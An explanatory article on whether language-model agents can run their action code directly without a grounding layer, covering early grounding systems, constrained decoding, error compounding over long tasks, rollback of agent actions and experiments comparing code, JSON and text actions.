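# Running the action code of language-model agents without a grounding layer

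## What a grounding layer does and what running code directly leaves out

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It outputs an action, receives the result and continues until the task ends. The model itself only turns text into more text. A program around it, called the harness, parses the model's output, runs the actions and returns the results, which lets the agent read a file, query a database or move a robot arm. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the most popular definition as agent = model + harness, and adds that neither "model" nor "harness" has a definition of its own.

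In each turn of the loop, the model reasons about its task and issues a tool call, such as one to run a command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's context, the text the model can see, and the model reasons again. According to *SkVM* (2026), a paper on running the same agent instructions under different harnesses, the model has no other contact with the outside world. Claude Code and OpenCode are two widely used harnesses.

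Developers decide what a harness does besides running calls, and an agent can work without a check before execution. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents one loop in six phases: setting up, building the context, calling the model, routing its output to a tool or to the user, collecting the tool's result, and checking whether the context has grown too long. None of these phases tests a proposed call before it runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a principle. Its harness leaves all reasoning to the model and "does not second-guess model outputs", although it does confine running code to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes the code can reach. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) counts the loop, the tool interface and context management as core parts, with safety limits and a verifier of finished work around them.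 In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines when to run validation, among other things.

### One request, two routes

Suppose a user tells an agent to "remove the old test database". The server holds three databases: `shop`, which customers use; `test_2024`, left over from a finished project; and `test_2026`, which the developers use every day. The environment offers an action primitive (a single operation it can perform) for deleting databases, the function `delete_database`, which takes a name as its argument.

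In the older design, the model writes a plan in plain language, such as "Find the test database from 2024 and delete it." A server can't run that sentence, so a separate module, the grounding layer, compares it with the operations the environment accepts and passes on the one that fits, `delete_database(name="test_2024")`. If none fits, the layer can reject the step.

In the newer design, direct execution, the model writes `delete_database(name="test_2024")` itself, and the harness parses the text and runs it. The call can be a JSON tool call, which names one function and its arguments in a common text format for data. It can also be part of a code action, a program that might loop through all databases and delete those that nobody has opened for a year.

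Running the code directly and using a grounding layer both end in the same call, so if the model gets that call right, the layer only adds work. When the call is wrong, the action lacks at least one of four properties.

| Property | An action has it if | A wrong version | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | it parses under the grammar of its language or format | `delete_database(name="test_2024"` | The closing bracket is missing |
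| Resolvable | the functions, arguments and objects that it names exist | `delete_database(name="test_old")` | The server has no database of that name |
| Applicable | the present state of the environment meets the conditions under which the action makes sense | `delete_database(name="test_2024")`, halfway through a final backup of `test_2024` | The call is right but comes too early |
| Authorised | the user asked for it, or a rule in force permits it | `delete_database(name="test_2026")` | The user meant the old database |

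Testing each property requires different information. Checking whether a call is well-formed requires only its text and a grammar. Checking whether it is resolvable also requires a list of functions and databases. Whether the call is applicable depends on the server's state at that moment, which may have changed since the agent last looked. Whether it is authorised depends on what the user meant by "old", which the server does not record.

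The call `delete_database(name="test_2026")` is valid code. If the agent's account has permission to delete databases, the call runs and returns a success message, and the developers lose their data. A wrong action that runs without an error message is a silent failure. A model can produce such a call because it misreads the request or because of a prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or tool result that steers the agent away from the user's task.

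### Two grounding layers from 2022

Early grounding layers came out of research on household tasks, where language models often wrote sensible instructions that could not be carried out. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked language models for plans in VirtualHome, a simulated household that accepts 42 basic actions such as "walk" and "open", each with the objects it applies to. The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, wrote plans for 88 everyday tasks. Human annotators judged 78% of the plans correct, but the simulator could execute only 8% of all the plans.

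The remedy was a translation step. Huang and colleagues first listed every permitted combination of action and object, 47,522 in all, and computed an embedding for each, a vector of numbers that places phrases of similar meaning close together. For a new task, the system looked up the most similar task in a set of worked examples and put that example into the prompt. The model then proposed several wordings for the next step only. For each wording *w* and each permitted action *a* the system computed a score:

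score(*w*, *a*) = C(f(*w*), f(*a*)) + β · P(*w*)

Here f is the embedding, C is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, P is the average log probability per token that the model assigned to its own phrase, and β is a weight. The permitted action with the highest score became the next step. The system replaced the model's phrase in the prompt with this action, so that the model continued from an action that could be performed in the household. If the highest score was below a threshold, the plan ended.

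For GPT-3, this raised the share of executable plans from 8% to 73%, and for Codex, a model trained on code, from 18% to 79%. Much of the gain came from the matching itself, since the rest of the procedure without it reached only 36% and 31%. But correctness dropped from 78% to 66% for GPT-3 and from 65% to 55% for Codex. With ten annotators, the standard errors are between 5 and 8 points, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, though it appears in both models.

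Huang and colleagues traced the loss to two kinds of error. The matching handled compound steps badly, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which have no single permitted action. Some plans also stopped too early, partly because the simulator lacked an action that the task required. So the permitted list accounts for some of the loss. Plans that people wrote under the same restrictions scored only 70% for correctness, less than GPT-3's unrestricted plans.

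Executability, as Huang and colleagues use the term, combines three of the four properties. A plan had to parse, contain only allowed actions and recognisable objects, and respect preconditions (the agent has to open the fridge before it can take out the milk). Matching against a list fixes the grammar and most of the names. It doesn't account for the state of the household, which neither the model nor the layer could observe, and most of the remaining failures presumably come from this. A layer that looks for the nearest permitted action will also tend to find one, even if it is the wrong one. Given "delete last spring's test database", it might well return a database that exists, but similar wording is a poor guide to whether the user meant that one.

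Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, brought the state of the environment into the choice. Their system, SayCan, controlled a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a repertoire of trained skills, each with a short label in English such as "find a sponge". At every step the system gave each skill two numbers. The language model supplied the probability that the label was a good next step, given the instruction and the steps so far. A value function, which Ahn and colleagues trained on successes and failures of the skills, supplied an estimate of the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's present situation. The system multiplied the two:

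p(skill succeeds | state) × p(label | instruction, earlier steps)

The robot carried out the skill with the highest product, and the system added that skill's label to the prompt. The process repeated until "done" had the highest product. When no apple was in view, "pick up the apple" scored low no matter how well it suited the request.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. When the researchers removed the value function and chose skills by the language model's probability alone, 67% of the plans were correct. In another variant, the model wrote freely and each step was then matched to the most similar skill, which is roughly the method of Huang and colleagues. This produced correct plans in 74% of cases. The researchers write in their introduction that performance nearly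 doubled, but the improvement in planning was more modest, with failures falling by about half, from 33% to 16%.

SayCan's advantage was largest on eleven instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen. It planned seven of them correctly, compared with four for the variant with matching and two for the language model alone. On fifteen instructions in plain, structured wording, the matching variant did slightly better than SayCan. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that the value function contributes little beyond knowledge of the present state. Ahn and colleagues attributed 35% of SayCan's errors to the value function's estimates of success. SayCan had no separate test for authorisation and relied on the language model's probability to determine whether a skill served the user's wish.

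### Letting the model write the robot's program

Both layers restrict the agent to a fixed list that somebody has to write, and SayCan also needs a trained estimate of success for every entry. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) objected that a request such as moving a can "a bit to the right" then works only if the list includes a skill for it. They had Codex write Python instead. The prompt showed the robot's available functions, followed by example instructions written as comments, each with the matching code below it. Codex then wrote code for new instructions in the same format. For "move rightwards until you see the apple", it wrote a loop that keeps setting a sideways velocity until the object detector reports an apple.

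The harness made few checks before running such a program. It rejected any program that contained import statements, names beginning with two underscores, or calls to `exec` or `eval`, Python's functions for running text as code. It then passed the program's text to `exec`, along with a dictionary of the functions the program was allowed to call. No module compared the program with a list of permitted actions or estimated whether it would succeed. In one version of the system, if a program called a function that did not exist, the harness found the unknown name in the parsed program and prompted the model to write that function too, instead of reporting an error.

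In simulated tests with coloured blocks and bowls, this approach completed 80% of trials on long tasks whose instructions and objects were new to the system, while a language model that planned in English completed 64%. On tasks that required exact positions, such as laying blocks along a diagonal, the code succeeded in 62% of trials under the same conditions, and the English planner could not attempt them. The English planner was a prompted model without SayCan's estimates of success. The comparison therefore supports using code rather than English to express actions, but it does not show how code would compare with a layer that uses information about the current state. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes every instruction is feasible and that they cannot tell in advance whether a program will be correct.

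This system is still grounded in the older sense of the word, which goes back to a 1990 paper by Stevan Harnad. In that sense, as Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2024) recall in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, grounding connects symbols with perception and movement in the physical world. SayCan and Code as Policies both rely on ready-made detectors and controllers to give the symbols their meaning. Code as Policies stopped translating the model's output into a permitted action, but kept the object detector and the motor control behind the functions. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code generation that also covers robots, still calls physical grounding the "central bottleneck", because code is discrete while a robot's movements are continuous and partly random.

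### The claim that the layer is unnecessary

In January 2024, Yang, Liu and colleagues turned this practice into a general claim about agents in *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand*, a survey of what language models gain from training on code. Section 6.2 covers how an agent picks an action primitive from a predefined set. Yang, Liu and colleagues argue that because modern models learn formal languages in training, the models' output can be "directly parsed and executed, eliminating the necessity for additional action primitive grounding modules". They contrast this with earlier agents, which planned in natural language and needed another module to turn each step into code.

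The claim covers JSON tool calls as well as Python programs. Yang and colleagues define code as any formal language that a machine can execute and a human can interpret, and they explicitly include fixed sets of functions.

In another respect the sentence is narrow, because the only module it calls unnecessary is the one that turns a step into a primitive. Read literally, it means that the model's output will be well-formed and will name primitives that exist. It does not cover the state of the environment or the user's permission. A developer in a hurry could easily misread it as saying that nothing is needed between the model and the database.

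The passage offers little evidence of its own. It cites systems that work this way, including Code as Policies, and notes that seven of the eight scenarios in an agent benchmark use code as the form of action. That count reflects the benchmark designers' choices and does not measure how often the resulting actions were wrong. Elsewhere the survey lists SayCan among the systems whose model generates predefined functions. However, SayCan's model only rated English labels, and a value function contributed to every choice, so SayCan is an example of a system with a grounding layer.

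*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later survey co-written by Ke Yang, the first author of the 2024 survey, also treats code as the natural link between a model and its environment. But it is more careful about the limits of code, describing action code as an interface to feasibility models, permission systems and validators, and "not a replacement for them". In one of its examples, a robot reaches for an object outside its range and the program reports no error. This position is consistent with the literal reading of the 2024 claim but rules out the careless reading.

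### What still rejects a call

An agent without a grounding layer can still have pre-execution checks, which are tests that can stop a proposed action before it takes effect. A grounding layer is one kind of check, and unlike the others it also translates. The screening step in Code as Policies is another kind. It blocks some of the ways a program could reach functions outside its dictionary, but it doesn't check where the robot's arm goes. Software that existed before the agent can also reject actions. Running the wrong calls from the database example directly shows how much that software catches.

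The call with the missing bracket fails to parse, so nothing runs. The model receives a syntax error that it can use to try again.

When an agent's code calls `delete_database(name="test_old")`, Python finds the function and runs it, and the database server returns an error because no such database exists. If the function name were wrong, Python itself would stop with an error, but only when it reached that line, because it doesn't look up names in advance. A program that deletes one database and then calls a function that doesn't exist will therefore have deleted the database before the error appears.

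Only a check written into the tool itself can stop `test_2024` from being deleted during its backup. The function may refuse to delete a database that another process is using, but if its author did not include that check, the deletion goes ahead and the backup is worthless.

Only the rights that the operating system and the database server grant to the agent's account can block the deletion of `test_2026`. These rights do not change with the request. An account that can delete one test database can often delete the other, in which case the server allows the deletion. Catching the mistake requires comparing the call with what the user asked for. The simplest way to do this is a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve the action before it runs. It works only if the user notices the wrong year in the name.

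## The theoretical case for direct execution and its limits

### What training on code provides

Whether an agent can do without a grounding layer depends first on what a language model learns from code. A model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters Θ to make this sum as large as possible over all tokens *t* in the training text:

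Σ log P(tᵢ | tᵢ₋ₖ, …, tᵢ₋₁; Θ)

The sum is the same for prose and code, and Yang and colleagues build their case on this. They distinguish pretraining from fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model trains on programs from public repositories, which hold an amount of text comparable to the prose used in training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller collection of examples for a particular set of functions, such as the tools an agent may call.

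Most code in public repositories parses, so a model that predicts such code well will mostly write code that parses. The same argument applies to the names of popular functions, which appear many times in the training text. It is weaker for a company's own `delete_database`, which the model may know only from a description in its prompt. The prediction loss also does not depend on what a program did when run. Some later training methods add that information by rewarding a model according to how its programs perform when they run. Fu and colleagues list several, including CodeRL and RLEF. Such rewards teach a model what works in the training environment, which may differ from the user's server.

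Near the end of their survey, Yang and colleagues concede that the main difficulty is teaching a model to select the right function and pass the correct parameters "at an appropriate time". Even in simplified web navigation, where the only actions are mouse movements, clicks and scrolling, getting the calls right often took a strong model and worked examples in the prompt. The point about timing leaves open whether an action is applicable when the model calls it, and a parameter can be wrong even if it names something that exists.

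Yang and colleagues are also cautious about whether training on code improves reasoning, which would help a model choose its actions. Their survey cites a 2022 analysis by Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot of results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of an early GPT-3 version without code training from 6.4% to 12.4%, and that of Codex from 19.7% to 63.1%. But these models differed in more than their exposure to code. In a separate comparison of small models, the difference between those with and without code training was under 3%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that direct experimental evidence of a causal effect is missing. This hardly affects their claim about parsing, but it weakens the case that training on code also teaches a model to choose the right action.

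### Masking the next token

Training makes well-formed output likely. Developers who want a guarantee use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the rules of a grammar. Before the model picks its next token, a program checks each candidate against the text so far, sets the probability of the forbidden ones to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, the new probability of an allowed token *s* at step *t* is

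P_C(s) = P(s) / Z_t

where P(s) is the model's own probability for the token, given everything before it, and Z_t is the total probability that the model gave to all allowed tokens.

Suppose a grammar accepts only calls to `delete_database`, whose `name` must be on the server's current list: `shop`, `test_2024` and `test_2026`. The user has asked the agent to remove the old test database, and the model has written `delete_database(name="test_` so far. The model's next-token probabilities are as follows, counting each year as one token for simplicity.

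| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the grammar | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `old` | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| `2024` | 0.30 | yes | 0.67 |
| `2026` | 0.15 | yes | 0.33 |
| any other | 0.05 | no | 0 |

Here Z_t is 0.45, the sum of the two allowed entries. After the year, the grammar accepts only the closing quotation mark, then only the closing bracket, and then the end of the call. The model can therefore no longer omit the bracket or name a database that doesn't exist.

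The mask more than doubles the chance of the right call, from 0.30 to 0.67, but it also more than doubles the chance of the wrong one. One attempt in three now deletes the database that the developers use every day, and the server reports success. Without the mask, half of all attempts would have named `test_old` and returned a harmless error, after which the model could have looked up the real names. In this example, guaranteeing a valid name turns some visible errors into silent failures.

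Nguyen and colleagues prove the favourable half of this result in general. If Y* is the correct answer, then

P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

because no Z can exceed one. Masking therefore never makes the correct answer less likely, as long as the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the correct answer satisfies the constraint. By the same division, any wrong answer that satisfies the constraint becomes more likely or stays as it was. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and letter puzzles, where all wrong answers cost the same. For an agent, a call that fails with an error and a call that deletes the wrong data have very different costs.

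The inequality also fails when the constraint excludes the correct answer. The best response to "remove the old test database" may be to ask which one the user means. A grammar that accepts only function calls gives that question a probability of zero.

Restricting output to a grammar can make a model worse at declining to act, even when the grammar allows it to decline. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 200 requests that one of ten listed tools could serve and 200 that none could. The prompt told the models to answer "None" when no tool fitted. Lee ran each request in English and Korean, both with free generation and with a mask that allowed only the ten tool names and "None". The mask reduced correct refusals in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and clearly raised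 them in none. It improved the choice of tool in all six. The mask turned a wrong response into a correct refusal in 698 cases, but in 545 of these the model had given no readable answer without it, so the gain came mostly from correcting the format of the answer.

Lee's result is compatible with the proof because Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as correct only in the prescribed form, whereas Lee also accepted a refusal inside a longer sentence. The mask forces a model that would otherwise write "The answer is None" to begin with a tool name or "None", and the most probable token among those allowed may well belong to a tool name. The models in Lee's test are far smaller than those behind most commercial agents, so the size of the loss may differ in those agents.

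### What a schema can and cannot guarantee

Constrained decoding forces a model's calls to match a schema, which lists the functions and the type of each argument. This guarantees that a call has the right form and names a function that exists, but not that the call is correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect on BFCL, a benchmark of function calls. The Llama and Mistral models tested there wrote valid calls every time without a schema, and adding one changed their share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points and the share of correct calls by 5.5.

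Restricting a model to calls that the interface allows can still be worthwhile when the interface is complicated. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, generated constraints from the published specifications of web services and applied them to open models writing JavaScript requests. In 395 tasks for four services, including Slack and Google Calendar, the models had to find the right web address and fill in the arguments. Constraints reduced the average share of addresses that did not exist in the specification from 31% to zero, and raised the average share of correct requests from 13% to 28%. The averages leave out models that produced no runnable code, so those with and without constraints cover slightly different sets of models. When the researchers supplied the address and left only the arguments to the model, 57% of the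 constrained requests were correct. These are older models, and GPT-4o reached 58% on the full task without constraints. Many of the errors that remained with constraints were requests that the service would have accepted but that did something other than the task.

Maninger and colleagues also describe a gap in their constraints that matters for code actions. The constraints cover only a single request, so if the model passes a variable instead of a literal value, as in `delete_database(name=target)`, they control neither the value nor its type. Ordinary grammars cannot track whether an earlier line defined `target`. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that the automata behind most constrained decoding are too weak for such dependencies, and proposes a decoder that aims to produce scripts free of runtime errors. According to *AGDecode* (2026),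 constraints on meaning are much more complex and slower to check than constraints on syntax.

In principle, the mask can also enforce rules about authorisation. *ChopChop* (2025) defines a constraint as any test that accepts some strings and rejects others, and calls a decoder sound if everything it produces passes the test. A developer who knows that nobody may delete `test_2026` can take the name off the list, and a sound decoder will never produce it. This works because someone wrote the rule down before the model began generating.

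The main obstacle for the other two properties is therefore missing information. Neither a grammar nor a list of functions shows whether a backup is running or which database the user meant by "old". The harness could check for a running backup just before the call, but a backup might start between the check and the call.

A mask that reads the list of databases from the server also does much of what the matching step of Huang and colleagues did in 2022, but it works while the model writes rather than afterwards. This removes the translation step, but the list must still be kept up to date, and the model can still end up with a permitted action that is wrong.

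In Fu and colleagues' view, action code connects the components that do the rest of the work but does not replace them. In a robot, perception modules detect what is present, feasibility models estimate which actions are possible, and safety layers block dangerous movements. Software counterparts include parsers that read the state of a screen, models of what the user intends, permission systems, and programs that validate results. The parsers and feasibility models help determine whether an action is applicable, while the intent models and permission systems help determine whether it is authorised. One system in their survey, AutoHarness, automatically generates code that filters out invalid actions before execution.

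### How errors add up over a run

A small error rate per action becomes a large one over a long task. If each step is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At *p* = 0.98, a 30-step task succeeds about 55% of the time.

Now add a pre-execution check that catches a share *c* of the wrong steps, and let the agent retry each caught step once, successfully in a share *r* of cases. A step then ends well with probability

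p + (1 − p) × c × r

With *c* at 0.8 and every retry successful, per-step accuracy rises to 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.996, and the success rate over 30 steps is 0.996³⁰, or 89%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the length at which a share *s* of runs still succeeds, ln(s) / ln(p), under the same assumptions of constant, independent accuracy and no recovery from errors. Half of all runs fail by about 34 steps at 0.98 and by about 173 steps at 0.996. Under these assumptions, a check that catches four errors in five lets an agent complete tasks about five times as long at the same success rate.

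Each assumption can fail, and some failures remove most of the benefit. The following figures are again for 30 steps, an average error rate of 2%, and a check that catches 80% of wrong steps.

| Assumptions | Runs that succeed without the check | Runs that succeed with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent and every retry succeeds | 55% | 89% |
| Only half of the retries succeed | 55% | 70% |
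| Every retry succeeds, but the check also blocks 2% of correct steps and the agent finds no way round | 55% | 49% |
| All errors fall in one task out of ten, where 20% of steps are wrong | 90% | 93% |

Retries fail when the model repeats the mistake that caused the block. If no retry ever succeeds and a blocked step ends the run, the check leaves the success rate at 55%, but most failures become runs that stop at a blocked step (36% of all runs), and only 9% of runs carry out a wrong action. A developer may well want such a check for a database but not for a search tool.

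Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of false blocks can cancel the check's benefit. In this model, the gain in completed runs disappears once the check permanently blocks about 1.6% of correct steps.

The last row of the table describes correlated errors. A model that misunderstands a request is likely to go wrong repeatedly in the same run, while other runs go smoothly. Fewer tasks then fail at the same average error rate, so the check can save fewer of them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model" that experiments have not confirmed as a law. It cites Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it derailed and rarely recovered.

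Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum as new words arrived, a task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They then inserted a chosen share of mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. Models that reasoned before answering were mostly unaffected. For models without such reasoning, a check may therefore also improve later steps if it keeps wrong results out of the context. A rejected call often stays in the context along with its error message, and the experiment does not show whether that does the same harm.

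A check that catches 80% of all errors might catch almost none of the silent ones. Checks find a missing bracket far more easily than a wrong year in a valid name, but Python would have caught the bracket anyway. Only experiments can show which errors real checks catch.

The model also does not distinguish between kinds of damage. Even under the most favourable assumptions, 11% of runs contain at least one wrong step that took effect. Reading the wrong file costs the user some time, but a deletion without a backup cannot be undone. For irreversible steps, the probability that a wrong action runs at all matters more than the share of tasks completed.

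### Ten calls in one script

The step model treats each call as a separate decision, but a code action can contain many calls. Suppose an agent has to clear out a larger server and writes a script with ten calls. The first lists the databases, the second fetches the date each was last opened, and the third selects those that nobody has opened for a year. Calls 4 to 10 delete the seven selected databases. But the server records only staff logins, so `shop`, which customers reach through a website, appears to have been idle for years and is among the seven.

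With ten single calls, the model would have received the list before making the first deletion and might have caught `shop`. In the script, Python passes the list directly to the deletions, and the model gets no output until the script ends. The model can add a check to the script, such as a line that stops it if the list contains `shop`, but only if it predicts the problem. It can also end the script after the third call and read the list, but this loses some of the convenience of code.

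Checking the script before it runs has a similar problem, because its text contains only `delete_database(name=d)` and the names `d` will take are not yet known. A check inside the `delete_database` function receives each name as the call arrives, so it works equally well for scripts and single calls, although it may lack information about the purpose of the rest of the script.

Scripts have an advantage too, since they can reduce the share of runs that contain an error. If a model writes ten deletions one by one, with an independent 2% chance of error each time, about 18% of runs contain at least one wrong call. If it writes the call once, inside a loop, with the same 2% chance of error, only 2% of runs go wrong, but all ten calls are wrong in those runs. The expected number of wrong calls is 0.2 in both cases, so whether the loop is safer depends on whether ten wrong deletions are more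 than ten times as bad as one. How often models get such scripts right has to be measured.

A crash can also leave it unclear whether a call took effect. If the connection breaks during call 7, three databases are gone, three remain, and the fourth on the list may or may not have been deleted. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message from a web service does not prove that nothing happened. The server may have completed the deletion and failed only to deliver its reply. Running the whole script again does little harm with deletions, since the missing databases just produce errors, but if the calls were payments, the agent would pay several people twice. A service can prevent this by keeping a lasting record of each request's identifier and recognising repeats. The agent's harness cannot add such a record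 to somebody else's service, however carefully it logs its own requests.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Databases handle half-finished work with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply this idea to agents. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction as a bounded sequence of steps, each with the model's context, an action and the resulting feedback. The transaction commits (makes its changes final) only if the run meets the task's conditions and preserves a set of invariants, which are statements that must stay true throughout. For the script above, one invariant could be that `shop` exists.

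*Cordon* (2026) implements transactions for agents that use several tools. It records the effects of the agent's actions in a staging area and can discard them before they become final. In 15 trials with prepared sequences of failed actions, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds. This time covers only the recovery operation, not any work by the model. On 45 risky workflows, a setting that rejects dangerous transactions reduced the mean time per task from 25.55 to 23.64 seconds because it ended risky runs before the agent had completed the later steps. The shorter time is not evidence that the agents did more useful work.

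Staging works as long as the agent doesn't need a reply from outside. An agent booking a flight needs the booking number for its next step, so the request has to leave the staging area. After that, the only remedy is compensation, a second action that counteracts the first, such as a cancellation. *SagaLLM* (2025) stores each operation's inputs, outputs and reasoning to determine later what to reverse. If a whole workflow fails, it uses a record of which steps depended on which to run several compensations in sequence.

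*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) uses compensation, which means undoing completed actions, only as a last resort. When an action fails, the system first retries it if the error looks temporary, then asks the language model for an alternative. If the failure persists, the system undoes the completed actions, starting with those that depend on others. If a compensation itself fails, the system reports an error. Otherwise the model receives a summary and can plan again. Evidence-Guided Recovery stresses that a compensation, like any other operation, needs permission and can fail.

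Many effects cannot be compensated for by a later action. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every service should offer an "undo" for each of its calls and state the limits in its reply. Some calls could be undone only within a certain time, and others not at all. A cloud provider might let a customer undo an action but keep the payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's change may require coordination with the work of a second agent that has already built on it.

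It would help to know, before running an action, whether it can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) starts from the classical planning definition, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. It derives a recovery path before execution, and criticises SagaLLM and similar systems because nobody can audit their rollback until afterwards. Fu and colleagues likewise recommend that an agent's plan name its rollback points and risky operations before anything runs. By this definition, reversibility depends on the state of the environment, just as applicability does. For example, the same call to delete `test_2024` is irreversible halfway through its final backup but reversible once the backup is complete.

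All of these methods need a trigger, such as a crash or a broken invariant. If the agent deletes `test_2026` instead of `test_2024`, no error appears, a condition such as "one test database fewer than before" holds, and the transaction commits. The deletion then has to stay reversible until a person notices the loss. A `delete_database` function that at first only renames the database and erases it thirty days later would give the developers a month to notice the mistake and undo it.

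## Experiments comparing code, JSON and text as the form of an action

An agent whose output runs directly can write an action as Python code, as a JSON tool call or as a line of text in a fixed format. Since 2024, researchers have had models do the same tasks using two or three of these forms and counted the successes. None of these experiments includes a grounding layer, so they compare only forms of direct execution. They mainly test whether a call is well-formed and names the right function and arguments.

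### CodeAct

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared code, JSON and text actions across 17 models. In the code version, called CodeAct, the agent writes Python each turn and gets back the code's output or an error message.

Wang and colleagues first tested the three forms on API-Bank, a collection of tool-use tasks. Each task required exactly one call, so loops and variables gave code no advantage. The researchers ran the model's call and compared the result with that of the correct call. For most models, code did as well as JSON and text or better. JSON was consistently the weakest form for open models, but commercial models handled it reasonably well. The researchers attribute this to familiarity, since all the models had seen a lot of code in pretraining and the commercial ones may have had extra training on JSON. This explanation fits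 the results but is still an inference, because they did not vary the training data.

Code's advantage was largest in the second test, which consisted of 82 tasks that typically require several calls to several tools, with a limit of ten turns. A GPT-4 version from November 2023 solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. The "up to 20%" in the paper's abstract comes from these results and means percentage points. The same model averaged 5.5 turns with code and more than 7.5 with the other forms. One version of GPT-3.5 improved even more, from 26.8% with JSON to 51.2% with code.

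Code was the best form, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. For two of those 12, all three forms tied, in one case at zero. Claude Instant did worse with code (20.7%) than with JSON (31.7%). No open model solved more than 16% of the tasks with any form, so the evidence for code comes almost entirely from commercial models that are now several generations old.

### Fourteen models on one benchmark

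In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of code and JSON with 14 Anthropic and OpenAI models released between November 2024 and July 2026. They used 309 entries from version 4 of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, each containing a request, a set of functions and the correct calls.

In the JSON condition, the model received the function descriptions through the provider's usual tool interface. In the code condition, the prompt contained a Python module of typed stubs, which are placeholder functions with the names and arguments of the real ones that only return the arguments they receive. The model wrote one script that imported and called the stubs. The harness ran the script, a scoring program read the calls from the script's printed output, and the run ended there. An entry counted as correct only if it included every required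 call with the right arguments, and a script that crashed scored zero.

| Model | JSON (% correct) | Code (% correct) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.1 | 80.3 | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | −19.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | −24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | −26.9 |
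| Mean of all 14 models | 78.6 | 77.0 | −1.6 |

Code was at least as accurate as JSON for 11 of the 14 models. But its average accuracy over all 14 was slightly lower, because the other three models did much worse with code. Without those three, average accuracy was 78.0% with JSON and 82.3% with code.

The abstract reports a gain of 10.6% for the GPT-5.6 family, but only Sol and Terra gained that much, and the average for the three GPT-5.6 models is 8.5 points. Sol and Terra are also the only models whose 95% confidence intervals for code and JSON do not overlap. However, their JSON scores were unusually low. GPT-4o, which is almost two years older, got 81.9% of the entries right with JSON, about as many as Sol did with code. Part of the apparent advantage of code may therefore be a weakness of these models with JSON, which Patel and colleagues do not explain.

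### A backslash in place of a line break

The three models that did badly with code, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, made the same mistake. Where a script needed a new line, they wrote the two characters `\n`, which stand for a line break inside a quoted string. The resulting script looked like this:

`import json\nfrom stubs import circumference`

Outside quotation marks, Python accepts a backslash only at the end of a line. If one appears elsewhere, Python rejects the script with a syntax error before running any of it. Scripts that fitted on one line still worked.

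The prompt had told the models to use real line breaks. The smaller GPT-5-nano received the same prompt and wrote correct scripts. Patel and colleagues conclude that the three models failed because they lack a capability, not because of the prompt. They also describe the three as older models, but GPT-5.4-mini was released seven months after GPT-5-nano and is also newer than GPT-5, so age alone doesn't explain the failure. Whether a model can write a well-formed script depends on how it was trained, and a developer can't infer this from the release date or the amount of code in the training data.

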